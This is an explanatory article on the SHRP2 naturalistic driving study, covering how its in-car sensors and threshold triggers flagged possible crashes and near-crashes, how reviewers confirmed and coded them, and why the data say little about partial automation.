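# The SHRP2 naturalistic driving study: how it found and coded crashes and near-crashes, and why that method fell short for partial automation

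## What naturalistic driving studies are, and what SHRP2 recorded

A naturalistic driving study uses cameras and sensors in people's cars, usually their own, to record their everyday driving for weeks, months or years. Drivers get no experimental tasks, and no experimenter rides along. The largest American study of this kind was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program, or SHRP2 (researchers mostly use the name for the driving study alone). The study recorded about 3,400 drivers in six parts of the United States from 2010 to 2013. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), a road-safety research center in Blacksburg, Virginia, coordinated the study and prepared its data for other researchers.

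The designers of SHRP2, and of the smaller 100-Car study before it, wanted to know what drivers do just before and just after a crash or near-crash, such as whether they are looking at the road and when they start to brake. They also wanted to record enough ordinary driving to tell whether the same behavior is just as common when nothing goes wrong. Researchers still use the recordings. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025), for instance, uses them to describe normal driving for engineers who design vehicle systems.

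Some everyday words have special meanings in this research. An *epoch* is a short stretch of recorded driving that researchers cut out for close study. A *crash* includes far more than police would report. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) gives VTTI's definition, which covers any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, as well as any unplanned departure from the road by at least one tire. A rollover counts as a crash, and so does clipping a curb on a tight turn. A *near-crash* is an event in which the participant, another driver, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal had to make a rapid evasive maneuver to avoid a crash. A *baseline* is an epoch that researchers sample from ordinary driving to see how common a behavior is when nothing goes wrong.

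SHRP2 defined a near-crash more loosely than the earlier 100-Car study. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) required a maneuver that "approaches the limits of the vehicle capabilities". Hankey and colleagues left that condition out for SHRP2, so the two studies' near-crash counts aren't quite comparable.

### What police reports, simulators and road tests miss

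Before naturalistic driving studies, most of what researchers knew about crashes came from the evidence left afterwards. The Transportation Research Board's *Strategic Highway Research* (2001), usually cited as Special Report 260, describes the weaknesses of that evidence. Investigators could see the damage, the injuries and perhaps skid marks, but they had to infer the speed. They often settled for the first harmful event they knew of, such as a collision with another car, though the events leading to the crash may have begun earlier. The data left out crashes that nobody reported to the police.

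Drivers' own accounts of crashes are of limited use. The National Academies' *Safety Focus Area*, a 2009 chapter on SHRP2's safety research, gives several reasons. People overrate their own driving, and after a crash they may fear liability. Crashes also happen so fast that drivers often cannot remember whether they braked or accelerated, and drivers do much of what they do without full awareness.

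Even if people remembered crashes better, police files would still lack data on driving without crashes, because an officer opens a file only when something has happened. Special Report 260 uses an example to argue for collecting these data. Suppose that a quarter of the drivers in a set of crashes were tired. This suggests that fatigue is an important factor only if tired drivers make up less than a quarter of all drivers on the road. If the share is the same, safety officials should look for other factors.

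Simulators and test tracks avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls what happens and can measure the response exactly. Dingus and colleagues objected that experimental situations change how people drive, and that nobody had proved the link between performance in such tests and real crashes. A road test with an experimenter in the car comes closer to real traffic, but Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017) point out in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* that the experimenters ask drivers to do specific tasks at specific times on specific roads. Researchers therefore can't learn from these tests how often drivers would choose to do those tasks, or whether they would wait for a red light.

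Naturalistic studies make it harder than experiments do to tell whether a behavior causes a change in driving. In an experiment, the researcher can assign phone calls at random and attribute a difference in driving to the call. In a naturalistic study, drivers choose when to phone. Drivers who phone a lot may differ from other drivers, and the moments they pick may differ from other moments, in ways that also affect risk.

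### The 100-Car study

VTTI first used the approach on a large scale in the 100-Car study, sponsored mainly by Virginia's transportation department and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety. The planning report for NHTSA justified the study on the grounds that crashes are rare and random and that crash records contain too little about the moments before them. *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, also named pre-crash data and data on ordinary exposure as a primary goal.

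Recruiters used flyers and classified ads to find commuters in northern Virginia and the Washington area. Of the 100 cars, 78 belonged to the participants, who received $125 a month. The other 22 were leased cars that VTTI lent out. Each car carried five cameras, along with radar, accelerometers and other sensors, for 12 to 13 months. Dingus and colleagues collected about 2 million miles of driving and almost 43,000 hours of data from 241 drivers. Of those drivers, 109 were primary drivers, and the rest were relatives and friends who sometimes borrowed the car. The team had picked many drivers under 25 and many who drove long distances, because it wanted to record as many crashes as it could.

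Participants drove with a camera pointed at their face, but Dingus and colleagues concluded that they adapted to the equipment within about an hour. The recordings contain plenty of severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and traffic violations, which is decent evidence that participants did not stay on their best behavior. This cannot prove that they drove exactly as they would have without the cameras, because there is no record of their driving without them for comparison.

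The study captured 82 crashes, most of them minor, and only 15 were reported to the police. That low share supported the case for putting recorders in cars, but 100 cars in one metropolitan area had produced far too few police-reported crashes for firm statistics about serious crashes. Dingus and colleagues had always meant the study to double as a pilot for a larger one, with something like 5,000 cars and perhaps 2,000 crashes.

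### How SHRP2 came about

The proposal that led to SHRP2 came before the 100-Car results. It appeared in 2001 in Special Report 260, which came out of a study sponsored by Congress. About 42,000 people then died on American roads each year, and the decline in the death rate had leveled off since the early 1990s. The committee behind the report proposed a large, time-limited research program, with safety as one of its four areas. For safety, the committee wanted a study of crash factors that would cover both minor and fatal crashes, include drivers who had not crashed, and collect precise data on what happened before crashes.

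The committee listed event data recorders (the "black boxes" that grew out of airbag systems), video at intersections and in vehicles, satellite positioning, police reports and interviews as possible tools, and left the choice to later planning. Congress authorized SHRP2 in August 2005. By 2009, according to the National Academies, the plan was to put instruments in the cars of 4,000 volunteers and record their driving for a year or more.

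The study included most of what the Transportation Research Board committee had wanted in 2001. One important difference was that SHRP2 relied on volunteers, whereas the committee had wanted vehicles chosen at random so that they would represent all vehicles on the road.

### The drivers and their cars

According to VTTI's coordination report, the Transportation Research Board's *Naturalistic Driving Study* (2015), recruiters aimed to enroll equal numbers of men and women across the whole age range, with extra drivers at both ends because the youngest and oldest have a higher risk of crashing. The sites recruited more than 18,000 people, and more than 3,000 of them took part for four months or longer. Under the terms of the consent form, about three-fourths of drivers would stay for one year and the rest for two. A federal Certificate of Confidentiality protected their identities against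 court orders and subpoenas, and VTTI thought recruitment would have been much harder without it.

Antin, Stulce and colleagues (2015), in a companion report also titled *Naturalistic Driving Study*, compared the sample with national data. Nationally, the middle age groups contain the most drivers, but SHRP2 has far more than its share of young and old drivers. This doesn't bias comparisons between drivers of the same age, but an average over all SHRP2 drivers must be reweighted before it describes American drivers.

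The data are also geographically skewed, because they came from six sites, none of them in California, Texas or the mountain states. Hankey and colleagues report that Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo each supplied more than 20 percent of the data, and Durham, North Carolina, about 15 percent. State College, Pennsylvania, and Bloomington, Indiana, each supplied more than 5 percent.

The planners preferred newer cars because their internal computer networks carry more usable signals. But the sites had trouble finding enough young and old drivers who owned them, so VTTI and the program's managers made older models eligible too. The coordination report sorts the cars into four classes.

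| Class | Which cars | Signals from the car's own network | Cars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | Models whose network codes were available to VTTI | Speed, plus brakes, steering, turn signals, wipers and headlights where available | 1,717 | 51% |
| Subprime | Mostly built after 2009, codes not available | Speed and accelerator position | 488 | 15% |
| Legacy | Built from 1996 to 2008 | Speed and accelerator position | 736 | 22% |
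| Basic | Built before 1996 | None | 421 | 13% |

These add up to 3,362 cars, though Hankey and colleagues give 3,358 for the finished database. For roughly one car in eight, researchers had only what the added sensors could measure. VTTI admitted the old cars to reach the youngest and oldest drivers, whom researchers most wanted to observe, so a disproportionate share of the thinnest data probably comes from those drivers.

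### Cameras and sensors

VTTI designed the recorder. The six sites shared about 1,950 units, so many must have been moved to a second car when the first driver left the study. According to SHRP 2's *Data Acquisition System (DAS) and Installation*, the recorder started and stopped automatically, ran the whole time the car was in use, and required almost no permanent changes to the vehicle.

Four cameras filmed continuously. One filmed the driver's face in black and white, so someone reviewing the video could work out where the driver was looking. Another filmed the hands, the steering wheel and the center console, which showed whether the driver was holding a phone, adjusting the radio or reaching for something. A third filmed the road ahead in color, and the fourth filmed the view out the back.

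The unit also had accelerometers, which recorded how hard the car sped up, slowed down or was thrown sideways, and rate sensors, which recorded how fast it turned. Radar detected vehicles ahead. The unit logged satellite position and light level, and it had a sensor for alcohol in the cabin air. Drivers could press a button to mark an incident. The car's own network supplied its speed and, in cars whose networks provided more data, braking and steering. VTTI's analysts later searched these signals for sudden changes, such as very hard braking, to find possible crashes.

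### One trip, from ignition to database

The recorder in each participant's car began saving data about 30 seconds after the driver turned the key, so it could miss early maneuvers such as backing out of a driveway. It encrypted the data and wrote them to a solid-state drive until the driver switched off the ignition, producing a *trip file*. Trip files don't match trips perfectly, because a drive of more than an hour could end up in several files, and the recorder could shut down early if the car's battery ran low.

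When the drive was about 70 percent full, a technician from the Tampa site swapped it for an empty one and put the full one into a local server, which copied the data and sent them to VTTI over a high-speed research network. VTTI put one encrypted copy straight into the archive and decrypted a second for automatic checks. These checked whether each signal was present, whether its values fell within a possible range, and whether the acceleration contained a spike that no real car could produce. Staff also inspected the video quality in a sample of ten trip files per participant per month.

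Only people who had signed a consent form could be in the study, but spouses, friends or parking valets might also drive a participant's car. VTTI's staff therefore reviewed the trip files by hand to check who was driving. Hankey and colleagues published the full counts. The sites collected 6,559,367 files. VTTI first excluded 75,370, mostly because they had no usable video (many were probably tests of the equipment on a workbench). Staff checked all of the remaining 6,483,997 files, and 5,512,900 of them, or 85 percent, passed.

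Most of the lost files, 684,733 of them, had an unknown driver who had probably not consented. Another 221,051 showed no driver at all, for example because the car was parked with its engine running. The remaining 65,000 or so were trips made before the driver had signed, by the study's technicians, or with people swapping seats along the way. All but nine of the 3,358 vehicles were driven at least once by someone who had not consented. One car had 4,927 files with such drivers.

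The number of trip files that passed varies widely between vehicles. About a third of the vehicles have 1,000 or fewer, while one has 20,939. An analyst who treats every trip as an independent observation therefore gives a few busy households a great deal of weight.

Hankey and colleagues report more than 4,300 years of driving data from SHRP2, which must mean the time cars spent in the study, including when parked. The Transportation Research Board's coordination report puts the distance driven at about 50 million miles, whereas *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* gives a little over 34 million. The driver check may explain part of the difference, but it removed only 15 percent of the files, so it can't explain all of it unless the removed trips were unusually long.

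The whole collection takes up about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. According to *Human Subjects Protections*, a chapter of the coordination report, the collection's creators hoped the next generation of researchers would use it the way earlier ones had used the Indiana Tri-Level study. That study, a crash investigation from the 1970s, served the field for more than 30 years.

### What the recordings leave out

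SHRP2 recorded each participating driver in detail, but everyone else only from the outside. If the car in front brakes suddenly, the video and radar capture the braking but don't show whether its driver was texting. The National Academies acknowledged this limitation before the recording began. The original plan included a second line of research, using overhead cameras to follow every vehicle through an intersection or a stretch of road. When SHRP2 received much less money than its planners had requested, they spent most of it on the in-car study, because smaller studies had already shown that in-car instruments worked. They funded only a development project for the overhead cameras, which was a loss for research on intersections, where 45 percent of reported crashes occurred.

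Later researchers have had to work around this gap. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2023) examines how the front car moves in the seconds before another car hits it. It uses only the SHRP2 rear-end events in which the participant's car was in front, because SHRP2 recorded that car's speed directly, ten times a second.

SHRP2 also did not record continuous sound; the coordination report's list of sensors includes no microphone that ran throughout the drive. A reviewer who sees a driver's lips move may guess that the driver is talking or singing, but can't hear the words, other cars' horns, or warning chimes. Passengers are hardly visible because the recorder took only one still picture of the cabin every ten minutes and immediately blurred it permanently. The blurred picture has enough detail to count people and perhaps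 guess their ages.

Nobody could have filled the last gap at the time. SHRP2's cars offered essentially no chance to watch people use *partial automation*, a system that steers and controls speed at the same time while the driver must supervise. The term belongs to a scale that the engineering society SAE International first published in January 2014, just after SHRP2's recording had ended. The scale divides the work of driving as follows.

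| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as in automatic emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises constantly and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
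| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Need not take over under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the driver is still responsible for watching the road at all times, even if the car has been steering itself for an hour.

More than a third of SHRP2's cars dated from 2008 or earlier. Some of the newer ones may well have had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a distance from the car ahead and counts as level 1 automation. Special Report 260 had mentioned adaptive cruise control in 2001 as a new technology that might change how people drive. Cars that also steered themselves for long stretches came later. Mercedes-Benz brought one of the first to American buyers in late 2013, as the recording was winding down, and Tesla released the steering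 function of its Autopilot system in October 2015.

The data would also have been poorly suited to studying such systems. Hankey and colleagues note that some cars provided data on when anti-lock brakes, traction control, stability control or airbags activated, but these devices intervene briefly in an emergency. Neither their list nor the coordination report's list of network signals includes whether the car was steering itself or keeping its own distance from the vehicle ahead.

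### The "first generation" label

Writers today sometimes call SHRP2 a first-generation study. The label came later, from Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used it in 2017 to distinguish earlier work from their own MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study (MIT-AVT), which recorded drivers using partial automation, most of them in Teslas. They wrote that the earlier studies ran "over the first decade of the 21st century" and tried to understand behavior right before and after crashes and near-crashes, "as marked by periods of sudden deceleration". They named SHRP2 as the largest and best known of these studies.

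The 100-Car study and the planning of SHRP2 date from the 2000s, but SHRP2 recorded driving from October 2010 to November 2013.

The description of the aim is fair for the analysis but fits the recording less well. Some studies of the period saved only the dramatic moments. In a University of Iowa project with teenage drivers, for example, the equipment kept data only when the car's acceleration crossed a threshold. SHRP2 kept data from shortly after ignition to the end of each trip, so anyone with the means can still study the long uneventful stretches. Fridman and colleagues criticized how little of such material earlier researchers had analyzed. VTTI's staff had at least glanced at nearly every trip to identify the driver. But coding what drivers did, second by second, across 5.5 million trip files was far beyond any team of human reviewers, so the analysts used the sensor signals to choose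 which moments to watch.

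## How sensor thresholds picked out possible crashes and near-crashes

VTTI found crashes and near-crashes in the trip files mainly by using *triggers*, rules that flagged a moment when a sensor signal crossed a threshold. A person then watched the video of that moment and decided whether anything dangerous had happened.

Hankey and colleagues list five ways an event could enter the SHRP2 data:

- A participant told the local site about a crash, or the site's staff noticed new damage on a car. Analysts then searched that car's recordings for the moment it happened.
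- Software in the recorder detected a motion that looked like a crash and sent a short piece of the data to analysts (automatic crash notification).
- A participant pressed the incident button. This marked the moment in the trip file and recorded sound for 30 seconds, so that the participant could describe what had happened.
- An analyst came across the event while watching video for another purpose, such as checking who was driving.
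- A trigger flagged the event when VTTI's programs searched the stored trip files.

In each case somebody checked the video before the event counted. Only the triggers searched the whole collection systematically.

### The triggers and their thresholds

VTTI wrote a dozen triggers. Some came from its earlier studies, and others used features new to SHRP2, such as matching each trip to a road map. Staff wrote the programs while they were still loading data, and Hankey and colleagues admit that they sometimes chose what was practical over what would have worked best.

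Several triggers use the *yaw rate*, which is how fast the car's heading changes. Others use *jerk*, which is how fast the car's acceleration changes.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | Slowing at 0.65 g or more | One reading is enough |
| Freeway deceleration | Slowing at 0.3 g or more | Freeways only; one reading is enough |
| Forward acceleration | Speeding up at 0.5 g or more | One reading is enough |
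| Lateral acceleration | 0.75 g or more to either side | Lasts at least 0.2 seconds |
| Yaw rate | A swing from 8 degrees per second one way to 8 the other way within 0.75 seconds | At least 30 mph |
| Swerve | The yaw rate's own rate of change goes through one full wave within 2 seconds, passing 15 degrees per second squared in both directions | At least 11 mph |
| Longitudinal jerk | Deceleration grows by more than 1 g per second for a full second | At least 11 mph |
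| Steering evasive maneuver | Lateral acceleration changes by more than 1 g per second for 0.8 seconds | At least 11 mph |
| Safety-system activation (four triggers) | Anti-lock brakes, traction control, stability control or an airbag activates | Only cars whose network provided the signal |

A car braking very hard, at 0.65 g, loses about 14 mph every second and can stop from 30 mph in just over two seconds. At 0.3 g it loses less than 7 mph per second, a rate many drivers reach when stopping at traffic lights. VTTI presumably set the lower threshold for freeways because drivers there seldom need to brake even that hard.

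A car traveling at a steady speed would have to reach a deceleration of 1 g to satisfy the jerk rule, about the most that ordinary tires can manage on dry pavement. Few braking maneuvers could have met the rule, and Hankey and colleagues report no results for it.

### An invented braking trace

Suppose a participant is driving at 40 mph on a city street when the car ahead slows for a turn without signaling. The participant brakes hard, eases off, and brakes hard again. A few seconds later, with the road clear, the participant's car hits a pothole. The accelerometer takes ten readings per second.

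| Seconds after braking begins | Deceleration | Readings at 0.65 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Rises from 0.05 g to 0.58 g | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.66 g, 0.71 g, 0.69 g | 3 |
| 1.2 to 2.3 | Between 0.40 g and 0.60 g | 0 |
| 2.4 to 2.5 | 0.67 g, 0.68 g | 2 |
| 2.6 to 8.9 | Below 0.60 g | 0 |
| 9.0 | 0.66 g | 1 |

Six readings cross the threshold, in three bursts. VTTI combined triggers that fell within a 2-second window into one potential event. The first five span only 1.6 seconds, so they count as one potential event even though the driver eased off in between. The reading at 9.0 seconds falls outside that window, so it counts as a second potential event.

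A reviewer watches both videos. In the first, the gap to the car ahead shrinks quickly and the participant brakes just in time, so the reviewer marks it as a near-crash. The second shows an empty road and a jolt, so the reviewer rejects it.

The reviewer could not have classified the first case from the sensor trace alone. If the participant had noticed a red light late, with nobody else nearby, the accelerometer might have recorded the same numbers, but the reviewer would have marked the event as normal driving.

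### What the reviewers accepted

For a near-crash, an event had to meet four criteria:

1. The participant's car touched nothing and did not leave the road.
2. The participant had not planned the maneuver. Someone who cuts sharply into a gap on purpose has not had a near-crash. But if that driver then meets an unseen car in the next lane, and one of them has to swerve, the event qualifies.
3. Someone, not necessarily the participant, had to steer, brake or accelerate to avoid a crash.
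4. The evasive action had to be rapid, given the time left before a collision.

Hankey and colleagues did not define "rapid" numerically. McClafferty and Walker explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) that people in near-crashes often have two seconds or less to respond, but that this is not a strict limit. Reviewers therefore had to use judgment to decide whether the least severe events counted as near-crashes.

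*Crash-relevant conflicts* met the first three criteria, but the evasive action was less urgent than in a near-crash, though more urgent than in a normal maneuver. VTTI set them aside without coding them further. It also set aside *non-participant conflicts*, in which the camera filmed other people's crash or close call, and *non-conflicts*, in which the sensors had correctly measured a normal maneuver.

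VTTI sorted the crashes into four levels of severity.

| Level | What it includes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, severe | An airbag deployment, an injury that warrants a doctor's visit, a rollover, damage that requires towing, a speed change of more than 20 mph in the impact, or an acceleration above 2 g | 112 |
| 2, moderate | About $1,500 or more in damage, or an acceleration above 1.3 g; most collisions with large animals and signs | 159 |
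| 3, minor | Contact or a road departure with little or no damage; curb strikes that could have ended worse | 633 |
| 4, low-risk tire strike | A tire clips something with little or no risk, such as a curb on a tight turn | 637 |

(Curb strikes don't count toward the speed-change and acceleration limits in levels 1 and 2, because hitting a curb can jolt a car violently without doing much harm.)

Hankey and colleagues report 1,549 crashes, but the four levels add up to 1,541. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* also gives 1,541. The other eight are apparently rollovers, since the larger total includes rollovers that VTTI left off its public data website.

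Levels 1 and 2 together contain 271 crashes, which VTTI considers likely to have been serious enough to report to the police, though nobody knows how many the police heard about. Of the roughly 1,500 crashes SHRP2 captured, more than four-fifths belong to the two least severe levels, and about two-fifths are tire strikes, which may be too minor for a driver to remember. The dataset therefore has plenty of data for studying curb strikes but very little for studying injuries.

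### How often the triggers were right

Hankey and colleagues counted how many of each trigger's flags the reviewers confirmed. The share they called "valid" includes crash-relevant conflicts, although VTTI then set those aside.

| Trigger | Crashes | Near-crashes | Crash-relevant conflicts | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% |
| Freeway deceleration | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% |
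| Anti-lock brakes | 456 | 1,462 | 2,549 | 4% |
| Yaw rate | 25 | 61 | 48 | 3% |
| Lateral acceleration | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% |
| Forward acceleration | 241 | 41 | 25 | 2% |
| Steering evasive maneuver | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% |
| Traction control | 96 | 22 | 101 | 1% |
| Stability control | 17 | 6 | 39 | 1% |
| Swerve | 32 | 17 | 28 | Under 1% |
| Airbag | 1 | 0 | 0 | Under 1% |

The incident button did better than every trigger except deceleration. Reviewers confirmed 2,062 presses, or 15 percent, though these include events the participant only witnessed. Some of the other presses came from new participants introducing themselves to the camera.

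These figures suggest that people reviewed roughly 340,000 flags across all the rows and the button. The deceleration row, for example, has 9,256 valid flags. If these were 22 percent of those reviewed, people reviewed about 42,000 flags in that row. The same calculation gives about 53,000 for freeway deceleration and 110,000 for anti-lock brakes.

That total is very approximate. A share that Hankey and colleagues round to 1 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and several triggers could flag the same moment. But they also report that reviewers watched parts of about 6.7 percent of the trip files. That is roughly 370,000 files, which suggests a similar amount of work.

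Most flags from even the best trigger, deceleration, were wrong. Excluding crash-relevant conflicts, only about 11 percent of them were crashes or near-crashes, compared with about 3 percent for freeway deceleration and under 2 percent for anti-lock brakes.

The reviewers also started with the most extreme sensor readings and worked down. This was a sensible way to find the serious crashes first, but it probably makes the shares in the table higher than they would be if reviewers had watched every flag, because milder flags would be less likely to be real events. Multiplying 22 percent by the number of unwatched deceleration flags therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many events remain in them.

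The triggers with the lowest shares were still worth running, because a search for hard braking alone would have found mostly near-crashes and missed many of the crashes. Crashes made up only 7 percent of the deceleration trigger's valid flags, and most of the others were near-crashes and milder conflicts. Crashes made up 80 percent of valid flags for the steering trigger and 79 percent for the forward acceleration trigger. Hankey and colleagues don't say what kinds of crashes these were, but the forward acceleration flags could come from cars being hit from behind, and curb strikes may explain many of the steering flags.

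### Why the near-crash count differs between publications

Hankey and colleagues give a total of 2,705 near-crashes, but list 3,950 in the deceleration row alone. One near-crash may set off several triggers and so appear in the deceleration, freeway and anti-lock rows. This overlap can explain why the rows add up to more than the total, but not why a single row exceeds it.

Hankey and colleagues don't address the mismatch. It may arise partly because the table counts flags, and a long near-crash with two bursts of braking more than two seconds apart could produce two valid flags. A more important reason may be that reviewers had confirmed many near-crashes that VTTI had not yet coded. The total of 2,705 covers events coded by then, and Hankey and colleagues call the database "dynamic" and say that VTTI would keep adding to it.

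The database grew from just over 3,000 crashes and near-crashes in January 2015, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Release of Enhanced SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Safety Data Website* (2015), to 4,254 in 2016. Wali and Khattak (2020), in *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems*, used 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes. They don't explain the increase either, but most of it must have come after May 2017, when a European team still found 2,710 near-crashes.

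Between the 2016 report and Wali and Khattak's data, the number of crashes rose by about a fifth, while near-crashes increased two and a half times. This fits the prediction of Hankey and colleagues, who had concentrated on finding crashes and expected far more near-crashes than crashes to remain undetected.

Two papers that both use "the SHRP2 near-crashes" may therefore use very different sets of events. This matters because many researchers study near-crashes in place of crashes, which are rarer. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) examined this practice again with SHRP2 data. Hankey and colleagues ask every researcher to state which version of the data they used and which events they left out.

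### Which events the triggers missed

A lower threshold catches more real events, but reviewers must also spend time on more harmless ones. VTTI leaned toward low thresholds and accepted the false alarms as far as its budget allowed. No threshold can catch an event that doesn't change the sensor signal.

Hankey and colleagues give the example of a near side impact, in which another car drives toward the participant's door and stops just short. If the participant is driving steadily and doesn't react, the accelerometer records nothing unusual. VTTI might then never learn of the near-crash unless the participant presses the button.

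The same problem arises when drivers don't notice a hazard. Dotzauer, Stemmler and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors, crash causation and everyday driving*, point out that most triggers based on a car's motion work only if the driver saw the danger and reacted. Suppose a participant drifts toward another lane while looking at a phone, and a driver in that lane brakes to make room. This can be a near-crash under VTTI's definition, no matter who takes the evasive action, but the participant's car neither brakes hard nor swerves.

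When a participant doesn't react to danger, a crash is easier to detect than a near-crash because the impact usually shakes the car. SHRP2 therefore probably captured too few near-crashes in which the participant was oblivious, compared with those in which the participant reacted. This is a problem for researchers who use the data to study distraction.

A trigger based on *time-to-collision* avoids the problem. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and course. Radar can measure it whether or not the driver is paying attention. SHRP2's cars had forward radar, but none of the dozen triggers used it. Hankey and colleagues recommended that later researchers run triggers on the processed radar data.

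The 100-Car study shows how much such a trigger can add. Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, calculated that only the forward time-to-collision trigger had flagged 33 percent of that study's safety-relevant events. Most of those events were minor incidents, which SHRP2 would have set aside anyway, so SHRP2 did not necessarily miss a third of its near-crashes. Still, VTTI went without a kind of trigger that had worked well for it before. (Forward radar would not have helped with the car approaching from the side.)

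Hankey and colleagues expect most of the undetected crashes to be minor, because reviewers watched the events with the most extreme sensor readings first. They are less confident about near-crashes, where hard braking is a poor guide to danger. A driver may brake hard with plenty of room, or miss a cyclist by inches after turning the wheel only slightly.

### Sorting the flags by computer

Sudweeks, at VTTI, tested whether a computer could reject some of the false alarms before anyone watched them. He used the 100-Car data, in which about 20 thresholds had produced more than 120,000 flags, of which only about 11,500 were valid. He was concerned about the cost of reviewing so many clips, and he also worried that people who watch thousands of harmless ones become less alert to the rare real event, though he had no measurements of this.

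He chose the yaw-rate trigger because it had found many valid events but also produced a great many false alarms. Reviewers had watched 51 invalid yaw-rate flags for every valid one, compared with about 2 for hard braking or acceleration. But VTTI couldn't drop the trigger, because 17 percent of the events had set off no other trigger.

Many of the invalid flags came from bad data. One car produced about 65,000 of the roughly 85,000 yaw-rate flags. Sudweeks removed that car and others with suspiciously many flags, and kept only sudden steering maneuvers that had set off no other trigger. Of the 10,950 flags left, 10,330 were invalid, 564 were minor incidents, 51 were near-crashes and 5 were crashes.

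The method compares the shapes of the yaw-rate curves. Sudweeks first turned each series of readings into a smooth curve and flipped some so that left and right swerves looked alike. He then stretched or shifted the curves in time until their peaks and valleys lined up. Next, he trained a statistical classifier to identify valid events by the shapes of their curves. He used roughly similar numbers of valid and invalid curves for training, because otherwise the classifier could have scored well by labeling everything invalid. He tested it on curves not used in training, 94 percent of them invalid as in the real data, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

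On average, the classifier kept 94 percent of the crashes and 83 percent of the near-crashes, and it rejected 42 percent of the invalid flags. That would have spared the reviewers about 4,300 clips. The report's summary instead gives 92 percent for crashes and 81 percent for near-crashes.

The gain is modest, because reviewers would still have had about 6,000 invalid flags to watch, or nearly 12 for each valid one, compared with about 17 before. They would also have lost about one near-crash in six. The figure for crashes is based on only five cases, so it is weak evidence of how many crashes the classifier would lose in a larger study. Sudweeks suggests that adding other information, such as whether there was a car ahead, might separate the curves better.

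### The European trial

Dotzauer and colleagues tried similar triggers in UDRIVE, a European naturalistic driving study of cars, trucks and scooters. They combined thresholds from SHRP2 with others from an earlier European project, euroFOT, and ran them on 1.4 million kilometers of driving. The triggers produced 1,555,219 flags, more than one per kilometer and about 50 per hour.

At SHRP2's rate of one crash or near-crash per 19,000 kilometers, that much driving would include only about 74 of them, so reviewers would have had to check about 21,000 flags for each one.

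UDRIVE's thresholds partly explain why it produced so many flags. Its hard-braking trigger was set at 3 meters per second squared, about 0.3 g, on every kind of road, whereas SHRP2 used that level only on freeways. The UDRIVE trigger produced 421,218 flags. Almost a million more came from lateral acceleration supposedly above 0.75 g, which is harder to believe because drivers would have had to corner near the limit of their tires about 32 times an hour. A sensor fault or a mix-up of units seems more likely, though Dotzauer and colleagues don't discuss either. The time-to-collision trigger, set at 1.5 seconds, produced only 417 flags.

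The team also developed thresholds that change with speed, which *A probabilistic framework for identifying safety critical events* (2017) describes as a way to reduce the hand coding of video. The program estimates how often each combination of speed and acceleration occurs in a sample of trips. It then draws a boundary around the common combinations that leaves out only a small fraction, say 0.5 percent, and flags whatever falls outside. Braking that is ordinary at 30 km/h can therefore be flagged at 120 km/h. SHRP2 applied the same idea more crudely by using a separate threshold for freeways.

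Dotzauer and colleagues warn that if their own thresholds find some kinds of event more easily than others, those kinds will be overrepresented in any later estimate of risk. They add that fixed thresholds have the same weakness when a study uses several at once, as SHRP2 did. Their remedy for the false alarms was to review a random sample of 200 flags for each type of trigger. Knowing each flag's chance of selection would let them estimate how many real events were among the unreviewed flags. SHRP2 couldn't make this estimate because it started with the most extreme readings.

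The UDRIVE team drew its first 1,200 flags but did not review them during the project. Its advisory board had strongly advised against anything beyond a very limited analysis of safety-critical events, and the team gave priority to coding ordinary driving. Half of the time-to-collision flags had a minimum below one second, but Dotzauer and colleagues warn that many may come from cars in slow traffic. Some of the hard-braking flags may come from speed bumps.

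## How people coded the seconds around each event

After a reviewer confirmed a crash or near-crash, a coder at VTTI watched it again and used all four camera views and the sensor readings to fill in 75 variables about the event, the driver and the road. VTTI calls this work *data reduction*, but most other researchers call it *annotation*.

Coders followed a data dictionary that defines each variable and its permitted answers. Hankey and colleagues describe version 3.4, from February 2015, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) applied to all the SHRP2 events. VTTI has kept revising the dictionary. The October 2015 version, *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data*, had grown to 95 variables, partly so that coders could also use it for trucks and motorcycles.

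### A braking car, from start to end

In this invented example, a participant is typing a text message when the car ahead brakes. The participant looks up and brakes hard, and the gap shrinks to a few feet before the other car pulls away. The coder records the times of four moments in milliseconds from the start of the trip file.

| Time in the trip file | What the coder marks | What the video shows |
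|---|---|---|
| 612.0 seconds | Event start | The brake lights ahead come on |
| 613.4 seconds | Start of the driver's reaction | The driver's face shows alarm |
| 615.1 seconds | Impact or closest approach | The gap is at its smallest |
| 617.0 seconds | Event end | Both cars are driving normally again |

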